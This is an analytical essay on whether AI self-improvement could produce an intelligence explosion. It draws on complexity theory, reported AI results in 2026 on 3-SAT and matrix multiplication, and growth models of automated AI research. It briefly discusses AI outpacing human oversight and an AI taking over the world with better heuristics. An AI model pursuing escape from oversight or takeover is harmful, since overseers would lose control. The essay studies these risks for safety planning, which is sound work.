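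The proof constructs, for any predictor, a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. The predictor gets every bit wrong, so it never learns the sequence. But the sequence can be described by the predictor's own code plus a few instructions to run it and flip each answer, so its complexity is at most the predictor's complexity plus a constant c for those instructions. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have a complexity above n, so the predictor's complexity must be above n − c.

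Some predictors only slightly more complex than n can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, so the bound is nearly exact. Although such predictors exist, Legg also showed that for any consistent set of axioms, there is a level of complexity beyond which no one can prove from those axioms that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level. If such proofs existed, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then run the predictor it named. The program would then be a simple predictor with very general abilities, which the first theorem rules out.

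Both results matter for a system that tries to improve itself. If a program rewrites its own code with no random numbers and no outside information, anyone who has the original program can reproduce its state after t steps by running it for t steps. Describing the new version therefore takes only the original program plus the number t. Even if the program used all 10^120 operations that the universe may have performed so far, writing down t would take only about 400 bits. Thinking alone can therefore add almost nothing to a system's algorithmic complexity, and by Legg's theorem it can barely raise the level up to which the system can learn everything. To go much further, a system has to take in information from the world, and that information may arrive slowly.

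An AI that works in this closed way can still become far more capable. A few hundred lines of code are enough for a program that would play perfect chess by examining every possible line of play, but it would never finish its first move. A program that finds good moves in a second is far more useful, and it may be hardly more complex in Legg's sense if a short program can discover it through self-play. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, calls it a fundamental open problem whether a system can deliberately invent "a more capable and so a more complex system", but the chess example shows that greater capability doesn't always require greater complexity.

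Legg's bound is also far from constraining today's models. A trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each take up 8 trillion bits, so the bound allows a model of that size to learn every sequence of complexity up to roughly 8 trillion bits, though no one expects it to come close. Few practical tasks require a predictor that can learn every sequence of a given complexity, including those designed to defeat it.

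Legg's result that the power of some predictors cannot be proved may be the more practical one for safety. As an AI's successors become more general, a developer will eventually be unable to prove what the next one can learn. Tests can still provide evidence, but they take time.

### Thinking faster and thinking better

Running a program a thousand times faster does not change its algorithmic complexity. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) therefore distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises rapidly far beyond human level.

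The best-known argument for an explosion is about speed. Suppose researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and AIs running on those computers then take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, after which the speed would be infinite. Hutter expects the laws of physics to stop the doubling before then, but only long after the world has been transformed.

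Hutter illustrates the difference with a society of software minds. If everything in their virtual world speeds up at the same rate, they notice nothing. People outside see events pass too quickly to follow. They could record what happens and study it in slow motion, but would fall further and further behind. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened at all if neither group experiences one.

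Walsh (2016) argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy (2017) replies in *The Singularity May Be Near* that an Intel 286 processor from the 1980s is too slow for live speech recognition but could do it if it ran faster. Both are right about their own examples. Extra speed produces a new ability if the existing program would eventually produce the right answer anyway, as with speech recognition on an old processor, but otherwise it only produces the same mistakes sooner.

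The two kinds of explosion would strain oversight differently. If an AI worked like a competent engineer but a thousand times faster, human reviewers could understand any piece of its work, but it would produce nearly three years' worth every day. Keeping up would require more reviewers, automatic tools or a good way to choose samples. If the AI had much better ideas than any engineer, more reviewers might not help, because none of them could judge the ideas. Takeoff speed would largely determine the first problem, while the second would depend more on how far intelligence can improve.

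### Problems that grow too fast

3-SAT is a standard example of a hard problem. Given a set of conditions, each of the form "A or B or not C", the task is to determine whether each variable can be made true or false so that all the conditions hold. With n variables there are 2^n combinations to try, so each extra variable doubles the work. Even at one operation per combination, the gigawatt data centre with 2025 chips, running at 10^22 operations per second, would need four years to try all of the roughly 1.3 × 10^30 combinations of 100 variables. With chips at the limit derived from Landauer's principle, which are three million times as efficient, the same data centre could try every combination of 121 variables in that time.

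Good algorithms do much better than trying everything. But most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves every case of 3-SAT in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. This is the conjecture that P ≠ NP. If it's true, the same limit applies to thousands of other problems, including finding the shortest route through a list of cities.

Walsh uses such problems to argue against an intelligence explosion. Even exponential growth in computing power can't keep up with an algorithm whose computing requirements grow faster than exponentially, and no amount of computing power makes an unsolvable problem solvable. He expects AI to exceed human intelligence, but doubts that an intelligence explosion will follow. Yampolskiy (2015) adds that if P ≠ NP, some problems will always have only approximate solutions, and better approximations will come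 from more hardware, not from more intelligence.

The writer Ramez Naam applied the argument to AI design. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, a designer with twice the ability can only produce a mind about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as before. An AI twice as intelligent as its creators could therefore design only a successor 70% as intelligent as itself, and self-improvement would die out.

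Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI and statistics, replies to all of these arguments in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam's AI could copy itself, which would give it a successor 100% as intelligent. His model also assumes a fixed amount of computing power, although an AI could use more. More generally, Gwern objects that complexity theorems usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases, which people rarely need. For example, programmers have found the shortest tour of 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Planning software routinely solves SAT problems with hundreds of thousands of variables, because problems from real tasks have structure that a solver can exploit.

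Gwern also points out that complexity theory ignores constant factors. Better code and specialised chips can make the same algorithm run many times faster, so an AI and a person who face the same theoretical limit can still perform very differently. How much this helps depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem, n. With a million times more computing power, an algorithm whose work grows as n² can handle a problem a thousand times larger, while one whose work grows as 2^n can handle only twenty more variables. For exponential problems, constant factors therefore add little to the case for powerful AI, which has to depend mostly on finding approximate solutions.

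The most persuasive part of Gwern's reply is that an AI could outcompete humans even if both face the same mathematical limits. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, compared with world champion Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882. The difference implies an expected score of 94% per game for the program. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches, even though neither player could come close to solving chess. The quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, similarly argues that to take over the world, an AI would only need better rules of thumb than ours, not perfect solutions to hard problems.

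Walsh had already conceded part of this. He writes that much of AI consists of using rules of thumb on problems that are intractable in the worst case, but that there are limits to how good those rules can be. He's right on both points, and for some problems even a rough approximation appears to be intractable. But his conclusion holds only if the tasks that matter for designing better AI are among these problems, and he gives no evidence that they are. In a 2017 paper replying to Walsh and to his own earlier arguments, Yampolskiy also points out that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

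Walsh and Yampolskiy also disagree about diminishing returns. Walsh notes that if a system's first improvement is half its original intelligence, and each later one is half the one before, its intelligence never doubles. Yampolskiy answers that shrinking improvements can still add up without limit, as in the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... But that sum takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. A planner would hardly notice the difference between growth that slow and a ceiling, unless each step took almost no time.

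Genewein and colleagues conclude that all these limits are real, but that it is hard to infer from them whether AI could cure ageing or simulate a human brain. Anyone who uses complexity theory to argue for a limit on a practical task has to show that the task requires exact answers to hard cases.

### A conjectured limit that turned out to be false

Many claims about what computers can't do rest on conjectures. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed one of the most widely used, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), in 1999. It holds that, for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with n variables in about 2^(εn) steps, so the worst-case running time grows exponentially with n. Researchers derived hundreds of other limits from it.

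The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which implies that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in 2^o(n) time, is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found such an algorithm on 16 October 2026 with no human input, and that the proof has been formalized in the proof checker Lean. OpenAI announced a disproof by one of its own models on 26 October. In both algorithms, the exponent of the running time grows roughly as n log log n/√(log n), which is smaller than any fixed fraction of n once n is large enough.

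As a fraction of n, the new exponent shrinks extremely slowly. Using logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constants, it is about 97% of n for a million variables and 66% for 2^100 variables. The omitted constants are large. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculates when an improved version of Anthropic's algorithm would overtake the best older methods. For problems with as many conditions as variables, which are relatively easy, this would take about 2^420 conditions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, finds that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions. Refuting one of the field's main conjectured limits therefore hasn't enabled computers to solve any practical problem faster.

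Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that many limits derived from ETH still hold, with very slightly smaller exponents, if researchers replace ETH with an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) from 1990. SH allows the exponent to grow slightly more slowly than in proportion to n, as it does in the new algorithms, but not as slowly as a smaller fixed power such as n^0.99. Under SH it also takes nearly exponential time to distinguish 3-SAT problems that have a full solution from those in which some fixed fraction of the conditions must fail. This supports Walsh's remark about the limits of rules of thumb, at least for the worst cases.

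SH may be false as well. In case it is, Brunner and colleagues offer a series of weaker conjectures, ending with the possibility that P = NP and 3-SAT has a fast algorithm. Legg's theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem don't carry this risk because they have been proven. A plan that depends on AI being unable to do something should therefore distinguish between a proof that it's impossible and the fact that no one has done it yet.

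### Matrix multiplication

Mathematicians now also have a proof of exactly how far one important algorithm, matrix multiplication, can improve. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the usual way takes about n³ multiplications, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Larger matrices can be split into quarters repeatedly, with the same saving at every level, so doubling n multiplies the work by only seven, and the total is about n^2.81.

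The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices can approach, using any method. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. The best known method had an exponent of about 2.376 by 1990 and about 2.371 by 2024.

AI then settled the question within two months. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a method with an exponent below 2.258 in late September 2026 and one with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. Several mathematicians re-proved the second result, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) writes out an algorithm. On 24 November, OpenAI published a proof that no method can do better.

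The proof assumes that a better method exists and derives a contradiction. Such a method would let someone repeatedly shrink networks that test whether all the items in a list are different, but a separate argument shows that these networks can't shrink below a certain size. OpenAI formalised the result in Lean, and *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports an independent rebuild that passed two separate proof checkers.

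This ceiling applies to any designer, however intelligent. If n is 2 or more, a method that always gives the exact product has to carry out at least half of n^(9/4) multiplications or divisions. When n is 10,000, the usual method uses a trillion and the minimum is 500 million, so no such method can reduce the number by more than a factor of 2,000. Methods that give approximate answers or exploit a special structure in the matrices may still do better. Maier expects no change in practical computing, because the exponent describes only how the work grows for very large matrices. AI training consists largely of matrix multiplication, but reaching this ceiling has not reduced the amount of computing it requires.

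Researchers who guessed the limit of the matrix multiplication exponent were wrong. They thought it could fall by about 0.37 from 2.371, but it could fall by only about 0.12, to 9/4. The rate of progress was also a poor guide. Between 1990 and 2024 the exponent fell by about 0.005, which looks very much like a curve that has reached its limit. At that rate, the remaining 0.12 would have taken about 800 years. AI did it in a few weeks in the autumn of 2026, which no one could have predicted in 1990 just from knowing that the limit was 9/4.

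## Growth models: how the ceiling and the rate interact

To estimate when AI will reach a ceiling, forecasters need a model of how research effort turns into progress. Many start from an equation for technological growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to a restricted case in which AI can replace all the remote research staff at AI companies and the amount of computer hardware then stays fixed. Software can still improve, through better training methods, network designs, data and the tools that let a model work as an agent. If these improvements alone made progress faster and faster, they would call this a software intelligence explosion. It would need no new factories or power stations, so it could be over before anyone could build them.

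### Deriving r

Let S be the level of AI software, on a scale where doubling S lets the same chips do twice as much research, and let L be the amount of research labour. In the model, S improves at the rate

dS/dt = δ × L^λ × S^(1−β)

where δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower if researchers duplicate more of each other's work. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β is above zero and represents ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives the proportional growth rate:

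growth rate = δ × L^λ × S^(−β)

With a fixed team of human researchers, L is constant, so the growth rate falls as S rises. A company has to keep hiring to hold the growth rate steady.

Once AI does all the research, better software itself supplies more labour. If C is the fixed amount of computing power, then L = C × S, and

growth rate = δ × C^λ × S^(λ−β)

Better software now speeds up growth by adding researchers and slows it down by using up the easier ideas. The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, determines which effect is stronger.

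Suppose λ is 0.6. If β is 0.3, then r is 2 and each doubling of S raises the growth rate by 23%, so each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before. If β is 0.6, then r is 1, all doublings take equally long, and growth is exponential. If β is 0.9, then r is two thirds and each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before. In this last case, S still rises without limit, but at a falling percentage rate.

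*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes r as the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. Cumulative input is all the research effort so far, so 200 people working for a year add twice as much as 100. If r is greater than 1, doubling the total effort more than doubles the software output, and the improved software supplies more than enough labour for the next doubling, which therefore takes less time.

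Human population is a historical example of accelerating growth. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, then 660, 140, 60 and 40 years for the next four doublings, the last of which ended around 2000. More people grew more food and had more ideas about how to grow it. Population growth has since slowed, largely because people have chosen to have smaller families. The acceleration therefore ended before population reached any physical limit, so a model in which only a physical limit stops growth may miss other causes of a slowdown.

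The same method works for chips. AI could design better ones and, with robots, build more of them. Davidson and colleagues add the r values of the feedback loops involved. If software and chip design each had an r of 0.6, progress from either alone would fade, but together they would have an r of 1.2 and progress would accelerate. So even if software alone can't sustain an explosion, a slower one that includes hardware could still happen.

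Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same ratio and concludes that developers should prepare for accelerating growth, although the evidence for such growth is inconclusive.

### Doubling the headroom adds eight days

A worked example shows how little a distant ceiling can matter to the timing. Let x be the number of OOMs that software has gained since AI took over the research. If λ − β is 0.3, as in the example where r is 2, and software starts out gaining one OOM a year, then

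dx/dt = 10^(0.3x) OOMs a year

The starting speed is close to the recent pace of progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites an estimate that software improvements double the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months, or about 0.8 orders of magnitude a year.

Each small gain dx takes 10^(−0.3x) × dx years. Adding these up gives the time needed to gain x OOMs:

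t = (1 − 10^(−0.3x)) / (0.3 × ln 10)

Growth of six orders of magnitude takes 1.42 years and growth of twelve takes 1.45, so doubling the headroom adds only about eight days. Halving the starting speed doubles both times, to 2.85 and 2.89 years. A planner who wants to know when the explosion will end therefore learns far more from the starting speed than from the headroom.

The result is very different if growth fades. With λ − β at −0.3, the equation is dx/dt = 10^(−0.3x). Three OOMs then take about 10 years, six take about 90, and twelve take nearly 5,800. A ceiling at twelve OOMs would hardly matter to anyone alive today, because AI would not come close to it in their lifetime.

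| How software improves | Years to gain 3 OOMs | Years to gain 6 OOMs | Years to gain 12 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating, rate 10^(0.3x) | 1.27 | 1.42 | 1.45 |
| Accelerating, half the starting speed | 2.53 | 2.85 | 2.89 |
| Exponential, one OOM a year | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Fading, rate 10^(−0.3x) | 10.1 | 89.9 | 5,762 |

In the exponential case (r = 1), doubling the headroom doubles the time growth takes to reach the ceiling. Headroom has the least effect on timing when growth accelerates strongly, and matters more as r falls towards 1. When r is below 1, headroom determines when growth ends in practice only if the ceiling is close.

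The starting speed can also matter more than whether growth accelerates. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after AI can do all the research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Suppose this raises the starting speed to ten OOMs a year. Exponential growth then covers twelve OOMs in 1.2 years, sooner than accelerating growth that starts at one OOM a year. Even fading growth covers the first three OOMs in a year, although it takes nine years to cover six. As Ord points out, AI that made research ten times faster without further acceleration would still produce a decade of progress every year.

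The ceiling has little effect on when an accelerating takeoff ends, but it has a large effect on how far software advances just before then. Suppose that in the first accelerating case a developer releases a new model every six months, and growth stops abruptly at the ceiling. The first model is 0.6 OOMs above the starting point and the second is 1.7. By the third release, at 18 months, software has reached the ceiling. That model is 4.3 OOMs above the second if the ceiling is at six OOMs, and 10.3 above it if the ceiling is at twelve. The developer gets the same number of releases, and almost the same amount of time, in both cases. But with the higher ceiling, people must apply what they learned from checking the second model to a third whose software lead over it is a million times larger than it would be with the lower ceiling.

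### A ceiling that slows progress as AI nears it

Real progress probably wouldn't run at full speed into a ceiling. A simple way to model a gradual slowdown is to multiply the rate by (1 − x/K), where K is the ceiling in OOMs. This factor is 1 at the start, one half when AI is halfway up, and zero at the ceiling:

dx/dt = 10^(0.3x) × (1 − x/K)

Growth speeds up and then slows down, so a graph of x over time is S-shaped. The table gives the peak growth rate and the time needed to gain the first three OOMs. A gain of that size might be enough to defeat a developer's existing oversight methods.

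| Ceiling | Years to gain 3 OOMs | Fastest growth, OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.27 | No limit |
| 12 OOMs | 1.39 | 177 |
| 6 OOMs | 1.57 | 5.6 |
| 4 OOMs | 1.87 | 2.1 |

Lowering the ceiling from twelve OOMs to six delays the third OOM by about two months. Lowering it to four adds nearly four more months. These delays are useful, but halving the starting speed with the ceiling at twelve would add almost 17 months. The ceiling has a much larger effect on the peak speed, because a higher ceiling gives the acceleration longer to build up. The peak occurs about 1.4 OOMs below the ceiling in all three cases.

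Early measurements would barely differ between these cases. The first OOM takes 9.0 months with a ceiling at twelve OOMs and 9.8 months with a ceiling at four. A company would have to know its starting speed to within a few per cent to detect the difference, but researchers can't measure software progress nearly that precisely.

The delay also depends on the form of the slowdown. In the ordinary logistic curve, the slowdown factor is 1 minus the ratio of S to its maximum. One OOM below the ceiling, S is a tenth of its maximum, so the factor is still 0.9. Here, a ceiling at four OOMs delays the third OOM by about three days, compared with more than seven months under the version in the table. Anyone who expects a nearby ceiling to provide a long warning therefore needs a reason to think that progress will slow well before AI reaches it.

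### When the returns start to fall

Davidson and colleagues at Forethought expect returns to diminish more steeply as a system approaches a physical ceiling, lowering r until it drops below 1 and growth stops accelerating. In practice, they write, accelerating growth is "always just one part of an s-curve".

Eth and Davidson give two reasons why fixed hardware must eventually limit software. First, signals take time to travel through a computer, and software can't improve faster than the machine can put the improvements into effect. Second, a machine of fixed size can run only a finite number of different algorithms, so one of them must be the best. That number is so large that knowing it is finite barely helps to locate the limit, and Eth and Davidson accept that r may fall for other reasons well before software reaches it.

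Eth and Davidson nevertheless suspect that the limit is far above the first AI that can do all the research. Humans were the first animals intelligent enough to do science, which gives us no reason to think they are the most intelligent possible. People also differ widely in ability, and societies keep gaining from larger populations and more specialisation. Eth and Davidson also point to how efficiently people learn, as Forethought's headroom estimate does. These are good reasons to expect some headroom, but they don't show how long r would stay above 1.

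That could matter far more than the height of the ceiling. Suppose growth accelerates as before for three OOMs, and r then drops from 2 to two thirds because researchers have used up the best ideas. The first three OOMs still take 1.27 years. The next three also take 1.27 years, because progress slows at the same rate it sped up. The last six take about 90 years. The ceiling is still at twelve OOMs, but for most purposes AI has stalled at six or seven.

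We can't tell which of these cases to expect from Forethought's estimate of about twelve OOMs for software, because it measures how much improvement is possible but not how the difficulty changes along the way. The estimate is also very uncertain. In the comments under *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, its author agrees that the uncertainty about the limit is "way bigger" than the range used in the simulations, and that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions more likely. By the arithmetic above, if r stays above 1, a higher limit mostly makes an explosion larger and barely changes its length.

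Ord lists several other places where progress could stop, so two intelligence explosions could end at different levels. A company might run out of training data for skills that people can't easily put into words, or the AI that starts the process might have a weakness that limits all its successors. A system could also become so large and complicated that improving it gets harder, long before it is close to optimal.

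### Physical limits as limits on the rate

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* takes a different approach to the limits, putting energy and information into the growth equation itself. The framework uses I for capability and gives an upper bound on how fast it can grow:

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ(t)

The first factor, Φ, represents how much an AI's existing capability helps it improve. The second, φ, depends on how fast a facility can process information. That speed is the lowest of three rates: how fast the facility can erase bits with its electricity under Landauer's limit, how fast it can move data in and out, and how fast its memory works. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* multiplies each rate by the largest gain in capability that one processed bit can provide. Bremermann's limit also restricts speed, and the Bekenstein bound, the most information that a region of given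 size and energy can hold, restricts storage.

The main theorem is that I can't become infinite in a finite time if φ stays finite and Φ grows no faster than in proportion to I. For example, if Φ equals I and φ is fixed at 2 a year, capability can grow exponentially at up to 200% a year.

A cap on electricity therefore doesn't rule out infinite growth by itself. In the worked example, software follows the equation dS/dt = 2.3 × S^1.3, with S starting at 1. The exponent is above 1, so the theorem doesn't apply, even though the amount of hardware is fixed. Another theorem in the framework shows that S would become infinite within 1/(2.3 × 0.3), or 1.45 years, at the latest. The twelve-OOM case takes almost that long. Halving the power would halve φ and, if the facility was working at its limit, double the 1.45-year bound. In these equations, the physical limits slow growth. A maximum level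 of software would have to enter through Φ, which would fall to zero at that level.

The bound depends on a constant for how much capability an AI could gain per bit, and nobody knows its value. Physicists can calculate how many bits a gigawatt can erase, but without the constant, a company can't use that calculation to estimate how fast its AI might improve.

Another problem is that the framework's proposed measure of capability has a ceiling. It compares an AI's errors on a fixed set of benchmarks with the lowest error that any system could achieve, and an AI with that lowest error gets a finite score. Capability on this scale can therefore never become infinite; at most, its rate of increase could. A company using this measure could see its AI's score level off near the maximum while the AI was still improving quickly at things the benchmarks didn't cover.

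The framework also includes a statistical test, in which an operator plots the rate of improvement against capability on logarithmic scales and checks whether the slope is above 1. If the data don't show a slope above 1, and the physical bounds and the condition on Φ both hold, the system counts as safe from a runaway under the framework. But noisy or scarce data would also fail to show such a slope. Ord raises a more basic objection, that the slope over one range doesn't determine what happens beyond it. An operator could measure a slope below 1 today and face an explosion after a new discovery, or measure one above 1 just before progress stalled.

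### Why the infinities are not predictions

In the accelerating case without a ceiling, S becomes infinite after 1.45 years. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects this to happen. As with infinities in physics models, it means the equation must stop being accurate at some earlier time. The equation can still be useful until then. If it fits for only 17 months, but software improves by six OOMs in that time, it will have described almost all of the growth that matters.

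It probably breaks down sooner than that, because an AI needs time to produce its successor. In the example, the first doubling of software takes a little over three months. The twentieth, at about six OOMs, takes two days, and the fortieth, at about twelve, takes 43 minutes. The twenty doublings between six OOMs and twelve take eight days in total. No one knows how to design, train and test a new generation of AI at that pace.

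Ord defines the generation time as the time one round of improvement takes. In audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. We barely hear the steps, so an equation with smooth growth works well enough. In AI research, the steps can last months or years. Improving the tools around a model may take seconds, developing a better training method may take months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips may take decades.

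Ord proves that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if two conditions hold. Generation times must shrink quickly enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and the improvements must add up without limit. The first condition holds if each generation takes half as long as the last, as in the speed explosion that Hutter describes. Even a fixed improvement per generation then makes capability infinite in a finite time. But if every generation takes at least, say, a week, only finitely many generations can occur before any given date, so capability stays finite at that date however large the finite improvement per generation is.

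A minimum generation time makes headroom matter again. Suppose the fastest possible generation takes four months and improves software tenfold, so growth can't exceed three OOMs a year. If growth otherwise follows the accelerating case, it reaches this limit after about a year and stays there. Six OOMs then take 2.43 years and twelve take 4.43. Doubling the headroom adds two years, compared with eight days without the minimum, which would give people several more generations of AI to study.

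Ord thinks it plausible that growth will go through several phases. Human research produces exponential growth at first. As AI takes over, the generation time falls towards the shortest that machines can achieve, and growth accelerates. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, until AI nears a ceiling and growth slows. If this is right, both the shortest generation time and the height of the ceiling affect how long the fast period lasts.

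Some growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Suppose each AI researcher's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another. The number of orders of magnitude then grows exponentially, so getting from six to twelve takes as long as getting from three to six. The usual equation, with S raised to a fixed power, leaves out this possibility. Ord considers it plausible but something of a special case when growth is smooth. Once he allows for generation times, growth that accelerates without reaching infinity becomes the normal result.

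Some measures can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. When an AI stops making mistakes on a given kind of task, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but its accuracy only reaches 100%. Similarly, an AI with unlimited effective compute might solve every problem that has a clear test of success and still be poor at work that is hard to score.

### What one measure of software leaves out

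The equation for r treats more AI researchers and better AI researchers as interchangeable, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* distinguishes them. If an AI becomes more efficient to run, a company can run proportionally more copies, as L = C × S describes. If training becomes more efficient, the company can build a more capable AI with the same computing power. Ord notes that the usual model covers only gains in running efficiency, so it is a model of an explosion in labour. He regards it as something like a lower bound, because the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

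In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. The standard equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks. AI can do some of them, and a fixed group of people does the rest. Each task contributes something the others can only partly replace.

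This version has two returns to research effort, and growth keeps accelerating only if both are above 1. The first measures how quickly AI becomes more efficient at tasks it can already do. The second measures how quickly the tasks that only people can do stop holding back research. If AI does 90% of the work and becomes a million times more efficient, the remaining 10% still limits progress. Moving everyone onto those tasks makes research at most ten times faster if no task can replace another, or about 370 times faster with the degree of replacement Tadepalli assumes. If AI learns new tasks but becomes no more efficient, growth fades because the company has to spread the same computing power over more work.

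AI software might be able to become twelve orders of magnitude more efficient, but if it could never learn a few essential research tasks, research would eventually move only as fast as people could do those tasks. The relevant ceiling would then be the share of research that AI can do, which we can't infer from any of the physical limits.

The models also leave out much of what goes into research besides labour. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that if researchers can't make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments, adding more researchers eventually stops helping, which makes a software explosion much harder to achieve. Holding the hardware fixed, on the other hand, could make the models underestimate the speed of a takeoff, because companies would probably keep adding chips during one. Eth and Davidson also assume that no government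 or group of companies deliberately slows progress, although they wrote partly in the hope that somebody would.

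## Evidence from research data on whether progress would speed up

In growth models, progress accelerates after full automation if r is above 1, but the models don't determine the value of r. No company has fully automated its research yet, so economists estimate r using data from years when people did the research.

### Estimates of r

The basic method compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Suppose algorithms in some field become twice as efficient every 9 months, while research effort doubles every 12 months. Each doubling of effort then produces about 1.33 doublings of efficiency, and this ratio is r.

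In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). They measured output by how much less computing power newer algorithms need to match older ones, and used publication records to estimate research effort. Their central estimates, which Alan Chan and colleagues discuss in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1, but the intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) include values below 1.

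Both measurements are crude. Language models depend on a network design that came from computer vision, so a count of language researchers misses some of the people responsible for the progress. This biases r only if the missing fields grew at a different rate from those counted. The output measure is crude because companies were using far more computing power every year while their software improved. Some innovations, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), save a lot of computation in large training runs but little in small ones. Chan and colleagues point out that r would therefore be lower if computing power stopped growing. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, so the true r could be higher.

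Computer chess has better data, because engine ratings give a score for every year instead of one average trend. Its r is also lower. Tadepalli lists a central estimate of 0.83, with a range of about 0.53 to 1.12, from a 2024 study by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho.

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate what Ho and Whitfill's figures would imply after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it has recently, progress would become ten times faster after about eight and a half doublings, or about 17 months.

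However, a λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, although the growth equation normally limits λ to 1. We can repeat the calculation with lower values of λ, adjusting β to keep r at 1.39:

| λ | β | Months until progress is ten times faster | Software gain by then, OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 | 2.6 |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 23 | 3.6 |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 37 | 6.0 |

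The same r is therefore compatible with a wait of one and a half years or three years. The slower cases also require more room for software to improve. If software could improve by only four orders of magnitude, progress could become ten times faster in the first two cases but not in the third.

The calculation may also underestimate the speed of progress, because it starts at today's pace. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and on one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that amounts to a day's work by a good researcher, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million such researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction, but even the low estimate of two million is far more than the thousands of researchers leading companies employ. Progress could speed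 up as soon as these AI researchers started work, unless they had too few chips for their experiments.

### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the acceleration

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Better researchers can partly make up for a shortage by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers' labour and computing power can replace each other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps how much research can be done, however many researchers there are.

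Economists often use this formula for research effort, here with equal weights:

effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is computing power for experiments and L is labour, both set to 1 at the start. If ρ is negative and labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and effort approaches 2^(−1/ρ). Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* includes a worked example with a ρ of −0.2, which corresponds to a σ of 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress only about 30-fold. With a σ of 0.5, the maximum speed-up is twofold. A 30-fold limit rules out endless acceleration, but a company near it would still make decades of progress in its first year, as long as new ideas didn't become much harder to find.

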